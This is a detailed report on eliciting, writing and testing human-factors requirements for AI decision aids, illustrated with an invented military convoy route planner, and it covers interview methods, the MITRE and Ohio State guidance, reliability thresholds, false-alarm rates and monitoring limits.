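The case for cognitive work analysis is weaker for AI than for other systems. The researchers report that people performed better in experiments with interfaces based on some of its concepts than with conventional ones, and that design teams have used parts of it to organise the crews of military aircraft. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated its use in designing self-organising teams of people and AI. Improvisation can also make it harder to assign responsibility. If the driver, the dispatcher and the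 software each contributed to a route, an inquiry might struggle to establish who chose it, so a military buyer may prefer a more rigid division of work.

Cognitive work analysis doesn't replace interviews either. Dominguez and colleagues point out that it is a way of representing work, and the analyst has to collect the facts by other means. A full analysis of a complex job can take several researchers three months to a year, and analysts seldom use all five parts together. The *Ergonomics* researchers suspect that a coarser version might be enough, because the detail in one of their own projects seemed to affect the final design less than the overall picture did. The buyer of a single route planner could therefore reasonably start with a rough version of the table above, made in a few days, and use it to choose the interview questions.

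### Choosing a method and counting the cost

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst doesn't yet know. The times and numbers below come from Dominguez and colleagues and from McDermott and colleagues.

| Method | When to choose it | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Decision Method | Hard cases are rare or difficult to observe | 90 to 120 minutes or more per interview | Experts who have lived through a hard case |
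| Knowledge Audit | The analyst needs to know what experts do that novices cannot | 60 to 120 minutes per interview | At least three or four experts |
| Simulation Interview | The analyst wants to compare how people handle the same case | 60 to 120 minutes per interview | At least three or four experts |
| MITRE's interview on automation | The system will include automation or AI | 90 minutes per interview, or 60 if shortened | At least three to five people per role |
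| Cognitive work analysis | The new tool may change who does what | Three months to a year in full | Several researchers trained in the method, and experts to check drafts |

For a project of six months to a year, Dominguez and colleagues suggest using either the Critical Decision Method or Militello and Hutton's three interviews, then making a table of the decisions that need support. For the planner, it would be sensible to use MITRE's interview with everyone and the full Critical Decision Method with the two or three people who have the best stories.

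Suppose three roles will use the planner: logisticians, dispatchers and convoy commanders. Nine 90-minute interviews, three for each role, would take 13.5 hours of experts' time. The analysts need much longer. Transcribing takes four to six hours for each recorded hour, so recording all nine interviews would add 54 to 81 hours. McDermott and colleagues advise analysts to think twice before recording and to rely on a good note-taker. Turning a set of interviews into a decision table then takes several people, working full-time, one to two weeks.

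Nine interviews cost little compared with building the software, but they may not produce enough hard cases. Suppose, for illustration, that one logistician in five has had a convoy reach an unsafe bridge. If a study interviewed three logisticians chosen at random, there would be about a 50% chance that none had this experience (0.8³ = 0.51). With five, the chance would be about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the study would need 14 to reduce it below 5%. These figures assume that everyone who has had the experience mentions it, but some may not if they found it embarrassing.

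Analysts can improve their odds of finding difficult cases without doing more interviews by choosing people who have handled such cases. They could read accident reports and ask supervisors who was on duty on the worst nights. Analysts can't use this sample to estimate how often difficult cases happen.

### Getting findings into the requirements

After the interviews, analysts label each useful statement in the notes with its theme, which researchers call coding. McDermott and colleagues advise keeping enough context for each statement to make sense alone. For example, "I want to annotate equipment status" needs a note explaining that the person may know of a fault that the system shows as fixed or has never recorded.

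If time is short, they suggest writing requirements only for some of the themes, either those with the most labelled statements or those likely to make the most difference. Counting statements is the worse rule for a system on which lives depend, because people talk most about what annoys them every day. Ten logisticians might complain about slow maps while only one mentions an overdue convoy.

A decision requirements table helps keep findings from being lost. It has a row for each decision, with columns for why the decision is hard, which cues people use, how they make it now and what design might help. In the table for the planner, the decision to hold the second convoy would have its own row, with the overdue report listed under cues. If the analyst also records which interview each entry came from, a developer who doubts an entry can check the notes.

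Many projects skip this analysis. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) found that AI development often does not follow best practice in human systems integration, the management process that brings human factors, training, staffing and safety into the purchase of a system. Dominguez and colleagues argue that neglecting such methods has wasted money and led users to reject software. Their claim is plausible, though they give no figures for the waste and make their living from these methods.

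Their account of Hallmark, a DARPA programme that developed decision aids for military space operations, is more useful because it includes their own mistakes. They think that modelling the operators' work early on would have helped the programme choose suppliers and helped those suppliers understand the job. Competition also prevented the two teams that evaluated the tools with users from openly sharing their findings. It helped that tool developers sat in on the reviews after each evaluation and heard the users' comments directly. It also helped that the evaluators sorted their findings by tool, so that each developer could see which ones to act on.

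A buyer can use *MIL-STD-46855A* to prevent some of these losses. Under the standard, the developer must keep the task analyses up to date during design and development and make them available to the buyer. If the design does not suit the people using it, the developer must change the design or restructure the tasks. At each design review, the buyer could therefore ask which requirement or task change resulted from each finding, or why the developer rejected the finding.

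The planner's developer would probably accept the first two findings, since the map can show both an overdue convoy and a turning point. The third is easier to lose because no screen feature obviously addresses it. Logisticians might need to plan one convoy a week by hand, or drive the main routes when they arrive, and neither is the developer's job. Someone on the buyer's side has to take responsibility for that finding, or it will go no further than the interview notes.

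## Writing requirements for a human-AI team and reviewing a design against them

The three findings from the interview about the flooded road do not oblige the planner's developer to do anything until someone writes each one as a contract requirement that an evaluator can check. Later, someone has to judge whether the design achieves the purpose of each requirement.

Two groups have done the most to help people write requirements for human-AI teams and review designs against them. MITRE, working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote general requirements for buyers to adapt. Researchers at Ohio State University wrote heuristics, rules of thumb that reviewers apply to a design using judgement.

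### Ten themes

In 2017 MITRE researchers screened 76 papers on automation, trust, robots and cockpit surprises, and summarised the 39 most likely to contain usable guidance. They sorted the guidance into ten themes and rewrote it as requirements.

| Theme | What the theme calls for | For the route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and how it got its result | Shows the load rating it assumed for each bridge |
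| Predictability | People can foresee what it will do next | Shows which road it would choose if a bridge closed |
| Directing attention | It points people to what matters, in time to act | Flags an overdue convoy |
| Exploring the solution space | It offers distinct options that people can compare | Offers two routes that do not share a bridge |
| Adaptability | It has more than one way to deal with the unexpected | Keeps enough fuel in reserve for a second route |
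| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override it | Obeys a logistician who rules out a bridge |
| Calibrated trust | People know when to rely on it and when not to | Marks the kinds of route on which it often errs |
| Common ground | People and machine keep their goals and assumptions in line | Shows which deliveries it treats as most urgent |
| Information presentation | People can read and interpret the display easily | Gives the fuel margin in kilometres as well as litres |
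| Design process | The design team studies the work and tests its ideas | Developer tries early versions with working logisticians |

The right-hand column applies the themes to the invented planner. MITRE uses interviews to tailor only the first eight themes, because the last two vary little from one field to another. The themes overlap, so a bridge's load rating could come under observability or calibrated trust. Either is fine as long as the contract includes it once.

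### About 140 general requirements

The 2018 guide by McDermott and colleagues has about 140 general requirements under the first nine themes and 23 recommendations to designers under the tenth. Most have a citation to the research behind them, and some also have an example or a note on their purpose. Nearly all use "shall".

Some of these requirements fill gaps found in the audit of the standards. One requires the system to show when its information was last updated, which would reveal the age of a bridge survey. Another requires the software to accept information that its algorithms did not take into account, so the logistician could pass on what the engineer said. A third requires the software to inform the user about anything it left out. The guide's example is a cockpit assistant that recommends a flight path and notifies the pilot that it did not consider the wind.

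A buyer should not copy the whole list into a contract. McDermott and colleagues warn that a single entry may combine several ideas, and that entries may contradict each other because no system needs them all. For example, one requires automation to be predictable "under all circumstances", while another requires it to sense how busy the operator is and adjust what it does. A planning tool that took over more work whenever the operator's phone rang would meet the second requirement but make the first much harder to meet. Many entries also use vague words such as "appropriate", which an inspector cannot check.

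### From troop speed to a condemned bridge

MITRE gives an example of tailoring a requirement to a tool similar to the route planner. The general requirement is that software accept information its algorithms did not initially consider, and the tool is a planner that calculates battery and fuel use. The tailored requirement is that a logistician or commander can enter what they know about troop speed, given the expected effect of casualties and the weight of supplies, and that the tool will use this to calculate fuel.

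The tailored version specifies the users, the information and the calculation that should change. An evaluator can enter a slower speed and check whether the fuel figure changes, which was not possible with the general version.

The example still has a gap. The sentence about entering the speed uses "shall", but the sentence about using it in the calculation uses "will", which does not bind a contractor in a military standard. On a strict reading, the developer must provide a field for troop speed but does not have to use the value. This is probably an oversight in a short example, but in a contract the same wording would make the more important part, using the speed in the calculation, unenforceable. The wording also does not specify whether the person or the software works out how much casualties slow the troops.

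For the bridge, the buyer could write five separate requirements (the time limit is illustrative):

1. The planner shall let a logistician mark any bridge as closed or limit it to a load that the logistician enters.
2. The planner shall recalculate every proposed route that crosses a marked bridge within 60 seconds.
3. The planner shall not propose a route that breaks a limit a logistician has entered.
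4. The planner shall alert the logistician to any convoy already under way whose route breaks such a limit.
5. The planner shall show each entry on the map, with its author and time, until a logistician removes it.

An evaluator could mark twenty bridges and check all five requirements in an afternoon. Because the planner can pass some and fail others, the developer learns exactly what to fix. The fourth requirement comes from the flood story, in which a second convoy was already on the road. A buyer who only reworded the general requirement would probably have missed it. The fifth protects against a mistaken entry by letting the next shift see whom to ask. Army planners interviewed for the guide wanted something similar, and McDermott and colleagues turned their comments into a request for a history of who changed what, when they changed it and when other users received the change.

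### Starting from what people said

Tailoring can also work in the other direction, from the interview notes to the requirement. McDermott and colleagues group similar statements under a theme and write a user story for each group. A user story is a sentence about who wants what, and why. In one example, a planner wants projections of fuel use, and the uncertainty in those projections, to plan resupply. They suggest user stories for teams that develop software in short cycles, or as a step toward requirements, which are more precise and easier to evaluate.

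For the first interview finding, the story could be "As a logistician, I want to know when a convoy on the same road is overdue, so that I can stop the next one before its last turning point." A buyer might turn it into a requirement that the planner raise an alert when a convoy is 15 minutes late.

This requirement is wrong, as the end of the story shows. If the second convoy will reach its last turning point ten minutes after the first was due to report, an alert at 15 minutes comes too late. The time limit has to depend on the second convoy's position, so the buyer should require an alert early enough to leave, say, five minutes to stop that convoy. (All these times are illustrative.) Readers would have missed the mistake if they had seen only the requirement, which is a good reason to keep the story beside it in the specification.

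The second finding, about keeping another route open, matches a general requirement to leave room in the initial plan for later changes. The tailored version could require the convoy to carry enough fuel to reach the destination by the alternative route from the last turning point. If the main route is 180 kilometres, the last turning point is at 120, and the alternative from there is another 150, the convoy needs fuel for 270 kilometres, 50% more than the main route requires. An inspector can check this with arithmetic, but the buyer has to accept that the extra fuel may displace supplies.

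The third finding is that logisticians learn the roads by planning routes. It fits only a recommendation that designers keep operators involved through meaningful tasks, and that recommendation contains nothing an inspector can measure.

### Making a reliability clause testable

One of the calibrated trust requirements is that the automation "convey system reliability in different contexts". It must distinguish situations where people can rely on it, situations that need closer oversight and situations where its performance is unacceptable. McDermott and colleagues took this requirement from a 2014 paper by Joe, O'Hara and others on teamwork between people and automation. An evaluator would struggle to fail a product on this wording, because a line in the manual about reduced accuracy in bad weather would arguably satisfy it. The buyer has to settle four things to make the requirement testable.

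The buyer must define what counts as an error. In one of the guide's examples, a targeting system is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. The guide adds that rain makes targets harder to find. Without that explanation, a user would not know whether to expect missed targets or false ones. For the planner, a route could count as wrong if any bridge on it cannot bear the heaviest truck, if a road on it is impassable, or if the convoy would run out of fuel. Unsafe bridges should have their own error rate because they are more serious than wasted fuel, which a logistician can tolerate.

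The buyer should then choose the contexts, rather than leave the choice to the developer, because a good score in a broad context can hide poor performance in part of it. If the planner gets 99% of 900 dry-weather routes right and 80% of 100 wet-weather routes, its overall score is 97.1%, which would mislead a buyer who needs it in the rain. But testing in narrow contexts takes a lot of data. If the developer spreads 600 test routes over 12 contexts, each has only 50, and a single error moves its score by two percentage points.

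The buyer also has to set the boundaries between the three situations. The planner's contract might use 98% and above for routes that people can rely on, 90 to 98% for routes they must check, and below 90% for routes they must plan by hand. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative, and choosing real ones is a separate problem.

Finally, the buyer must specify what the logistician sees. The buyer could require the planner to show, beside every proposed route, the category that the accepted test report gives to that route's context. An inspector could prepare 30 situations, ten from each category, and compare the labels with the report. Any wrong label would be a failure, and two inspectors would reach the same verdict.

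"Convey" suggests that somebody understands the message, but the testable version requires only that the label appear, so an inspector would pass small grey text that everybody ignores. The buyer can find out whether logisticians understand the label only by testing it with them.

The label also describes a group of routes, whereas the engineer's phone call is about one bridge. On a dry day with a recent survey, the planner would label the route over the condemned bridge reliable. Although correct for the group, the label would be wrong for this convoy, and it might make the logistician less likely to hesitate.

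Two other losses are easier to fix. The planner will be used in contexts that nobody tested, so the buyer can require a fourth label, "untested". The buyer can also state in the contract who repeats the tests after a software update.

The trade still seems worth making, because nobody could enforce the original wording. The buyer can keep that wording beside the requirement as a statement of purpose. An evaluator could then cite it when objecting to the small grey text, though it would carry less weight than a "shall".

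### Fourteen heuristics for a design review

Requirements catch only the problems that their writers thought of. A reviewer who looks at the whole design may notice others before the software is finished.

McDermott and colleagues include a form for reviewing a design. The user rates the system high, medium or low on each theme, then explains what works and what needs improving. They tried it in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. Users could see what the software was working on after they gave it a command. But when the software started a plan by itself, the plan appeared in a list and users had to find out why. Written answers became shorter and less useful as the form went on, so the guide recommends asking the questions in an interview.

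Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer a more detailed review. They organise it by five macrocognitive functions, which are kinds of thinking that a team does in real work. Their fourteen heuristics, in shortened form, are:

| Function | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Event detection: noticing that something has changed | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that patterns stand out |
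| Sensemaking: working out what it means | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the world; show data in context |
| Adaptability: changing what one does | Use the least assertive technology that will work; defer to people; let people vary how involved they are |
| Perspective-shifting: looking at it another way | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
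| Coordination: working together | Explain how the system works in general; explain the current decision; make modes clear; make behaviour predictable; reveal when the system is out of step with the world |

A hospital heart rate alarm illustrates the heuristic on data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off the alarm repeatedly. If the display shows the runner's normal rate next to the current one, a nurse can see that the threshold is wrong for this patient.

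Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo reviewed 120 articles and drew up a list of requirements for machines. Eight practitioners used the list to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised it. Another thirteen practitioners, with one to 25 years' experience, then evaluated two technologies each. They scored every requirement from 1, "clearly violated", to 5, "clearly applied", and wrote a short reason for each score. The researchers revised the list again based on these comments and published it.

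### How assertive the machine is

The heuristic on assertiveness comes with a scale of how strongly a machine can intervene in someone's work. The right-hand column below shows how the scale applies to the planner.

| Degree | What the technology does | The route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Acts without the user's input | Reroutes a convoy by itself |
| Hard stop | Blocks work until the user meets a condition | Will not release an order without a new bridge survey |
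| Interrupting | Breaks in and waits for an acknowledgement | Covers the map with a warning that the logistician must close |
| Recommending | Suggests, filters or draws a conclusion | Proposes one route |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to what it treats as important | Colours the bridges with old surveys |
| Displaying | Shows information without ranking it | Lists every bridge with its load rating |
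| Nothing | Does nothing and shows nothing | Is switched off |

The assertiveness scale differs from the ten levels of automation in the FAA's guidance, which rank how much of the job the machine does. A hard stop does none of the logistician's work, but it is near the top for assertiveness because nobody can get past it. A buyer could therefore specify both, for example by requiring a planner that suggests one route but interrupts only when a bridge limit has changed since the logistician last looked.

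Jalaeian and colleagues count any software that filters information or draws inferences, which includes all AI, as at least moderately assertive. A planning tool that leaves impassable roads off the map without telling the user would therefore be making a recommendation, even if it never proposed a route.

Designers need not always choose the bottom of the scale. Assertive technology can make people perform much worse when it is wrong, so designers should weigh the benefit of a strong intervention against that harm. The balance depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm an error does, so a reviewer can use the scale to find good questions about a design but not to answer them.

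### Scoring the planner

Suppose a reviewer examines an early prototype that draws one route as a thick line, fills in the fuel load and waits for the logistician to press "accept". Load ratings and survey dates are two clicks away. The logistician can reject a route but cannot yet enter a bridge limit. The scores below are invented.

The reviewer gives the prototype a 2 on "use the least assertive technology that will work" because it recommends a route before the logistician has looked at the roads, and a wrong recommendation could send a truck onto a bridge that can't hold it. A less assertive design might show the roads and their limits first, then offer its own route once the logistician has sketched one.

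A second reviewer gives 4 because sketching every route would take too long with twelve convoys waiting, and the prototype neither blocks the logistician nor acts without approval. Both scores are defensible. The reviewers disagree about how busy the depot is, so they could settle much of the dispute by asking the logisticians or watching a shift.

The heuristic on being out of step with the world is more demanding, because a display must reveal when the system's picture of the world is wrong even if the system cannot detect the error. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest putting the system's output beside related information so that a person can spot a mismatch. The prototype hides the information that would expose a bad rating, so the reviewer gives it a score of 1.

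The developer then adds each bridge's rating and survey date to the map, along with the time the last convoy crossed and any note from a logistician. The score rises to 4 but not to 5, because a bridge that has weakened without anyone reporting it would still look sound on the map.

The written reasons are more useful than the numbers here because a developer who receives only a "1" has to guess what to change, while a comment like "the survey date is two clicks away" makes the problem to fix fairly clear.

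### How much weight the scores can bear

Reviewers often disagree, even when they use the same method. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies of three common usability methods, found that any two evaluators of the same system agreed on between 5% and 65% of the problems. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. One of the three methods was heuristic evaluation, and the Ohio State review is a method of that type. The studies compared the problems evaluators found, not their scores on a fixed list, so the figures may not apply exactly to the Ohio State review.

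The simplest remedy is to use several evaluators. If each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular problem (an illustrative figure) and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 78% with three evaluators (1 − 0.6³) and 92% with five. Evaluators from the same company may share blind spots, so the real gain is probably smaller. Averaging their scores would be a mistake, because a 2 and a 4 would become a 3, hiding a disagreement that somebody needs to investigate.

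The heuristics also need testing, as Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge. Their 21 practitioners helped make the wording practical, but the study did not measure whether designs with higher scores lead to better decisions. The paper doesn't include the practitioners' scores, and the researchers revised the heuristics again after the last evaluation.

A contract that demanded an average score of 4 would therefore give a false impression of precision. The buyer could reasonably require a review by at least three people outside the developer's company and a written answer to every score of 1 or 2.

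### Comparing three lists

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) provides a third list in its policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, which makes eleven recommendations. Four apply to AI in general and include labelling its output and exposing its biases. The other seven are for safety-critical uses such as aviation, healthcare and military operations. According to its *Advocacy and Public Policy* page, HFES issued the statement in October 2023 and still lists it among its approved policies.

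| Subject | McDermott and colleagues | Jalaeian and colleagues | HFES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can take control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How far to rely on the system now | Reliability by context | Its confidence, and clues that it is wrong | Its confidence, and the reliability of its data |
| Correcting the machine's information | Yes, explicitly | Only in general terms | No |
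| Changes in the software's behaviour | Draw attention to them | Help users to foresee them | Retrain users after every update |
| Tests with users | Recommended to designers | Not a heuristic | Required for safety-critical uses |
| Who answers for the result | The people using it | The people using it | The developer |

The three lists agree that people need reasons, an accurate picture of the machine's limits and a way to take over. The lists share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the MITRE guide for three of their heuristics. The MITRE guide and the HFES statement both cite a 2004 review of trust in automation by Lee and See. The guide also cites a 1997 work by Billings for its rule against removing the operator from command, and the FAA credits the same work for its version of the rule.

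HFES covers two subjects that the gap audit marked as absent. It calls for new training whenever the developer updates the software. It also argues that safety-critical AI should have to be shown to be at least as safe as manual operation, both where it works well and where it doesn't. The safety argument comes closest to requiring that logisticians plan better convoys with the planner than without it, but it doesn't address the overall quality of the plan.

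The sources disagree most sharply about responsibility. Jalaeian and colleagues begin their heuristic on deferring to people with "users are responsible for system outputs", and McDermott and colleagues also hold people ultimately accountable. HFES instead recommends that developers assume liability, arguing that holding users accountable is inappropriate because they often have a limited understanding of what the AI can do in a given situation.

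The positions are closer than these statements suggest, because both research teams treat responsibility as a reason to give people control. The Ohio State researchers cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down while pilots fought to regain control, in two crashes that killed 346 people. They also warn that overloaded people will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled. A buyer could hold the logistician responsible for ignoring a limit that the planner displayed clearly, and the developer responsible if the planner failed to display it. That would not settle who is responsible when a bridge's official rating was out of date.

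The lists also differ on how much to simplify. Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to "organize—but not reduce—data", because a reviewer cannot notice what the software has removed. McDermott and colleagues want the software to combine information and do calculations in advance, to spare the user effort. A route planner that replaced twenty bridge ratings with a single "route safe" symbol would meet McDermott's requirement but not Jalaeian's. Its map could meet both by showing the symbol for the whole route and the rating at each bridge.

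Adjusting the division of work causes a similar conflict. In one of the MITRE guide's examples, a change in the weather leaves an operator with eight missions to replan, and an assistant detects the heavier workload and starts calculating new routes for review. The Ohio State heuristic instead lets users decide when to do more or less themselves. An assistant that steps in unprompted helps most when people are too busy to ask, but it also changes their job when they have the least attention to notice.

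### When explanation adds work

All three lists call for more information about the machine, which someone has to read. HFES says a system should show its reasons, its ability to handle the current and upcoming situations, its mode, its assessment of the situation, the reliability of its data and its confidence. With twelve convoys waiting, that makes 72 items. At an illustrative five seconds each, the logistician would spend six minutes reading about the planner before looking at any of the roads.

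The research gives this worry a little support. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways of presenting AI advice on managing diabetes. Written explanations and confidence levels improved people's accuracy. Charts of past performance produced only a borderline improvement, which the researchers attributed to the extra mental effort of reading them. The MITRE guide requires a system to show its past performance in specific contexts, but a buyer should not assume that a detailed record will help as much as a short explanation.

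van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on showing people the inner workings of automation. Only two found a higher workload. In one of those, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from a rating of physical effort, which the researchers suspected was due to more reading. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction. The results were most promising where people supervised the automation or responded to its proposals, as the logistician does. However, twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, who may not read a display as a logistician would on a night shift.

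Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies, however, did not establish that this kind of transparency improves task performance on average. Both reviews can be right if the effect depends on what designers show and where they put it.

Experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe, suggest that the placement of information about automation matters. Operators reported a lower workload when the display showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, along with other feedback. They detected fewer process deviations when an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. The experiments differed in more than the position of the information, so they don't prove that position caused these results. For the planner, they give some support for printing the load rating and survey date on the bridge itself,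 where the logistician is already looking, and leaving the planner's accuracy record a click away.

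## Setting numerical limits for reliability, monitoring time and workload

The planner's reliability clause used 98% and 90% as placeholders, which the buyer now has to replace with real figures. Designers can look up a letter height in standards, but few such figures exist there for cognitive work. The Volpe draft says a decision aid should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. The FAA's 2016 chapter advises against more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring. Some workload scales run to 100, but there is no agreed score at which the load becomes too high.

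### Where the 70% rule came from

Cardosi and colleagues took the 70% rule from the FAA handbook by Woroch and Zingale, who cite two pieces of evidence for it. The first is an experiment in which advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft succeeded 80% of the time and still led to better performance than no advice. The second is Dixon and Wickens (2006), *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, which they cite for the claim that alerts are useful once they are about 70 to 75% accurate.

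Dixon and Wickens ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems for failures, with help from an imperfect automated aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the FAA, later tabulated the results. The aids were right either 64% or 80% of the time. People did worse with the 64% aids than with no aid in all four comparisons, and two of the differences were statistically significant. They did no better with the 80% aid than with no aid. Neither experiment tested a 70% aid, so the results are decent evidence against a 64% aid in this task but not evidence for a 70% one.

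The 70% figure comes from a 2007 review by the same two researchers. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63 to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which were also in the earlier review. They used the size of each effect instead of a score for its significance. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, but the interval ran from 39 to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossing point.

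Only one of the 12 studies involved air traffic control. It found almost no effect from an aid that was 67% reliable and a moderate benefit at 75%. Rein and colleagues warned that experienced controllers already do so well that even an aid that is 80 or 90% reliable might worsen their performance.

The draft's rule also applies evidence about alerts to recommendations, where errors can do more harm. A drone pilot can check a false alert by looking at a gauge, whereas a logistician who accepts a wrong route may lose a truck. Read literally, the rule favours a planner that gets 30 out of 100 routes wrong. Even so, 70% has become a convention. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) calls it the "standard" threshold and uses it to justify testing people with an AI that was 60% accurate.

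### Later tests with AI advice

Newer experiments have found benefits at and below 70% reliability. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They worked faster and more accurately when the AI explained its verdicts than when it gave no explanations or when they had no AI. People did no better with the unexplained AI than with no AI.

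Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested lower levels of reliability. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answers. Without the AI, they were right 55% of the time. Li and Steyvers scripted the AI's answers so they could vary how often it was right and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

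| AI's accuracy | Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The 70% rule would have excluded all five versions of the AI, but all five helped. The least accurate version helped as much as any other because people could tell when to ignore it. However, people saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. A logistician might wait days to find out whether a bridge held, or might never find out.

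An aid with reliability above 70% does not always help either. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. The 82% aid did not make them reliably faster than working alone, and the 50% aid slowed them down. The aids helped somewhat when the shapes were hard to tell apart.

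*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a reason why there may be no single cut-off. In its mathematical model, whether an AI helps depends on how capable it is and how much of its information the person already has. Even a very weak AI helps if the overlap is less than half, but above that a weak AI does harm, because the person treats its view as independent and in effect counts the same evidence twice. The more overlap there is, the more capable the AI must be before it helps. So an AI planner that read the same bridge surveys as the logistician would need to be much better than one that also read river gauges. The model describes an idealised decision-maker, and the overlap would be hard to measure for a real planner, but the prediction is plausible.

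### When most warnings are false

All these studies treat reliability as the share of cases the aid gets right, which can mislead when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner checks 1,000 routes, of which 50 are unsafe, and flags 90% of the unsafe routes and 10% of the safe ones. It gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. It is right about 900 routes, or 90%, but only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct. A planner that never warned anyone would be right about 950 routes, or 95%.

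The next table keeps the same planner and changes only the number of unsafe routes.

| Unsafe routes in 1,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true | Planner's reliability | Reliability of never warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% | 80% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 90% | 99% |

A logistician in a flooded region would experience the same software very differently from one on good roads, who would probably learn to ignore it.

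This problem arose with the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other, defined here as within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Engineers tested 30 versions on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that had come within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. When Rein and colleagues counted every pair for which the tool correctly gave no alert as a success, its best score was 96%. When they left those pairs out, its best score was 19%, and even in the best version only about one alert in five was true. Whether the tool passes the 70% rule therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts aircraft that no controller would have worried about.

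An aid can help even when most of its warnings are false. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of warnings that were true and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, people did much better with cues even though only 23% of them were true, perhaps because they could dismiss a false one at a glance. The benefit may be smaller when warnings take longer to check, as they do when checking a bridge.

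The calculation can account for how bad each kind of error is. The illustrative planner misses 5 unsafe routes and gives 95 false warnings, while a planner that never warns misses 50. If a missed route and a false warning were equally bad, the silent planner would be better, with 50 errors against 100. The planner that warns is better once missing an unsafe route is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false warning (95 ÷ 45). For a convoy on a weak bridge, the ratio is surely far higher. The comparison assumes that the logistician acts on every true warning. Text that Cardosi and colleagues set aside for guidance on alarms supports weighing the two errors in this way. The alarm rule next to it advises only that false alarms should not be so frequent that users come to mistrust the system.

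A reliability requirement therefore needs two rates and a description of the test cases. The buyer could write, "On 1,000 routes from past convoys, 50 of them unsafe, the planner shall warn about at least 45 of the unsafe routes and no more than 95 of the safe ones." The silent planner would fail this requirement. The buyer has to choose the routes, because a developer could fill the set with easy ones, much as distant aircraft raised the Conflict Probe's score.

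Fifty unsafe routes are still too few to judge a planner reliably, because one that really detects 90% of unsafe routes would score below 90% in about 38% of such tests by chance. A tester can instead collect 500 unsafe routes, measure the detection rate on those, and then use the true proportion of unsafe routes to calculate how many warnings logisticians will see in an ordinary month.

### Twenty minutes of monitoring

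The note accompanying the FAA's 20-minute rule refers to laboratory studies in which people's monitoring of automation got worse in as little as 20 minutes. This wording means 20 minutes was the early end of what researchers saw, not a point at which everyone's attention fails.

A second weakness of the note is that it describes people who became complacent about automation while they had other tasks to do, but the rule covers people who have nothing else to do. It is also uncertain whether results from simple watching tasks apply to more complex work. Partly for this reason, Wohleber (2019) tested 131 people supervising several simulated drones. Unlike participants in standard vigilance experiments, drone operators switch between subtasks with help from automation.

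The logistician's job is mostly like the drone operators', with phone calls to take and fuel loads to adjust. But if the buyer let the planner dispatch convoys after five minutes unless someone vetoed them, the logistician might do little on a quiet night except watch. The 20-minute rule is easy to enforce here because an evaluator can check it against the roster. A developer could also easily evade it by adding a trivial form to fill in every 15 minutes and arguing that the work was no longer pure monitoring.

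A neighbouring rule may be more useful. It recommends periods of manual control during long stretches of automation, to keep people alert and preserve their skills. It gives no interval, but it fits the finding that logisticians learn the roads by planning routes. Planning one convoy by hand every two hours, for example, would serve both purposes.

The buyer could find a better interval by planting unsafe routes throughout a trial shift. As an illustration, suppose 12 logisticians each see five planted routes every half-hour, which gives 60 chances to catch one. If they catch 85% during the first 90 minutes and 70% after that, the buyer has a reason to interrupt the monitoring before 90 minutes. But planted routes appear much more often than real unsafe routes, and people may watch harder when they keep finding something, so the limit in normal work could well be shorter.

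### Workload scores

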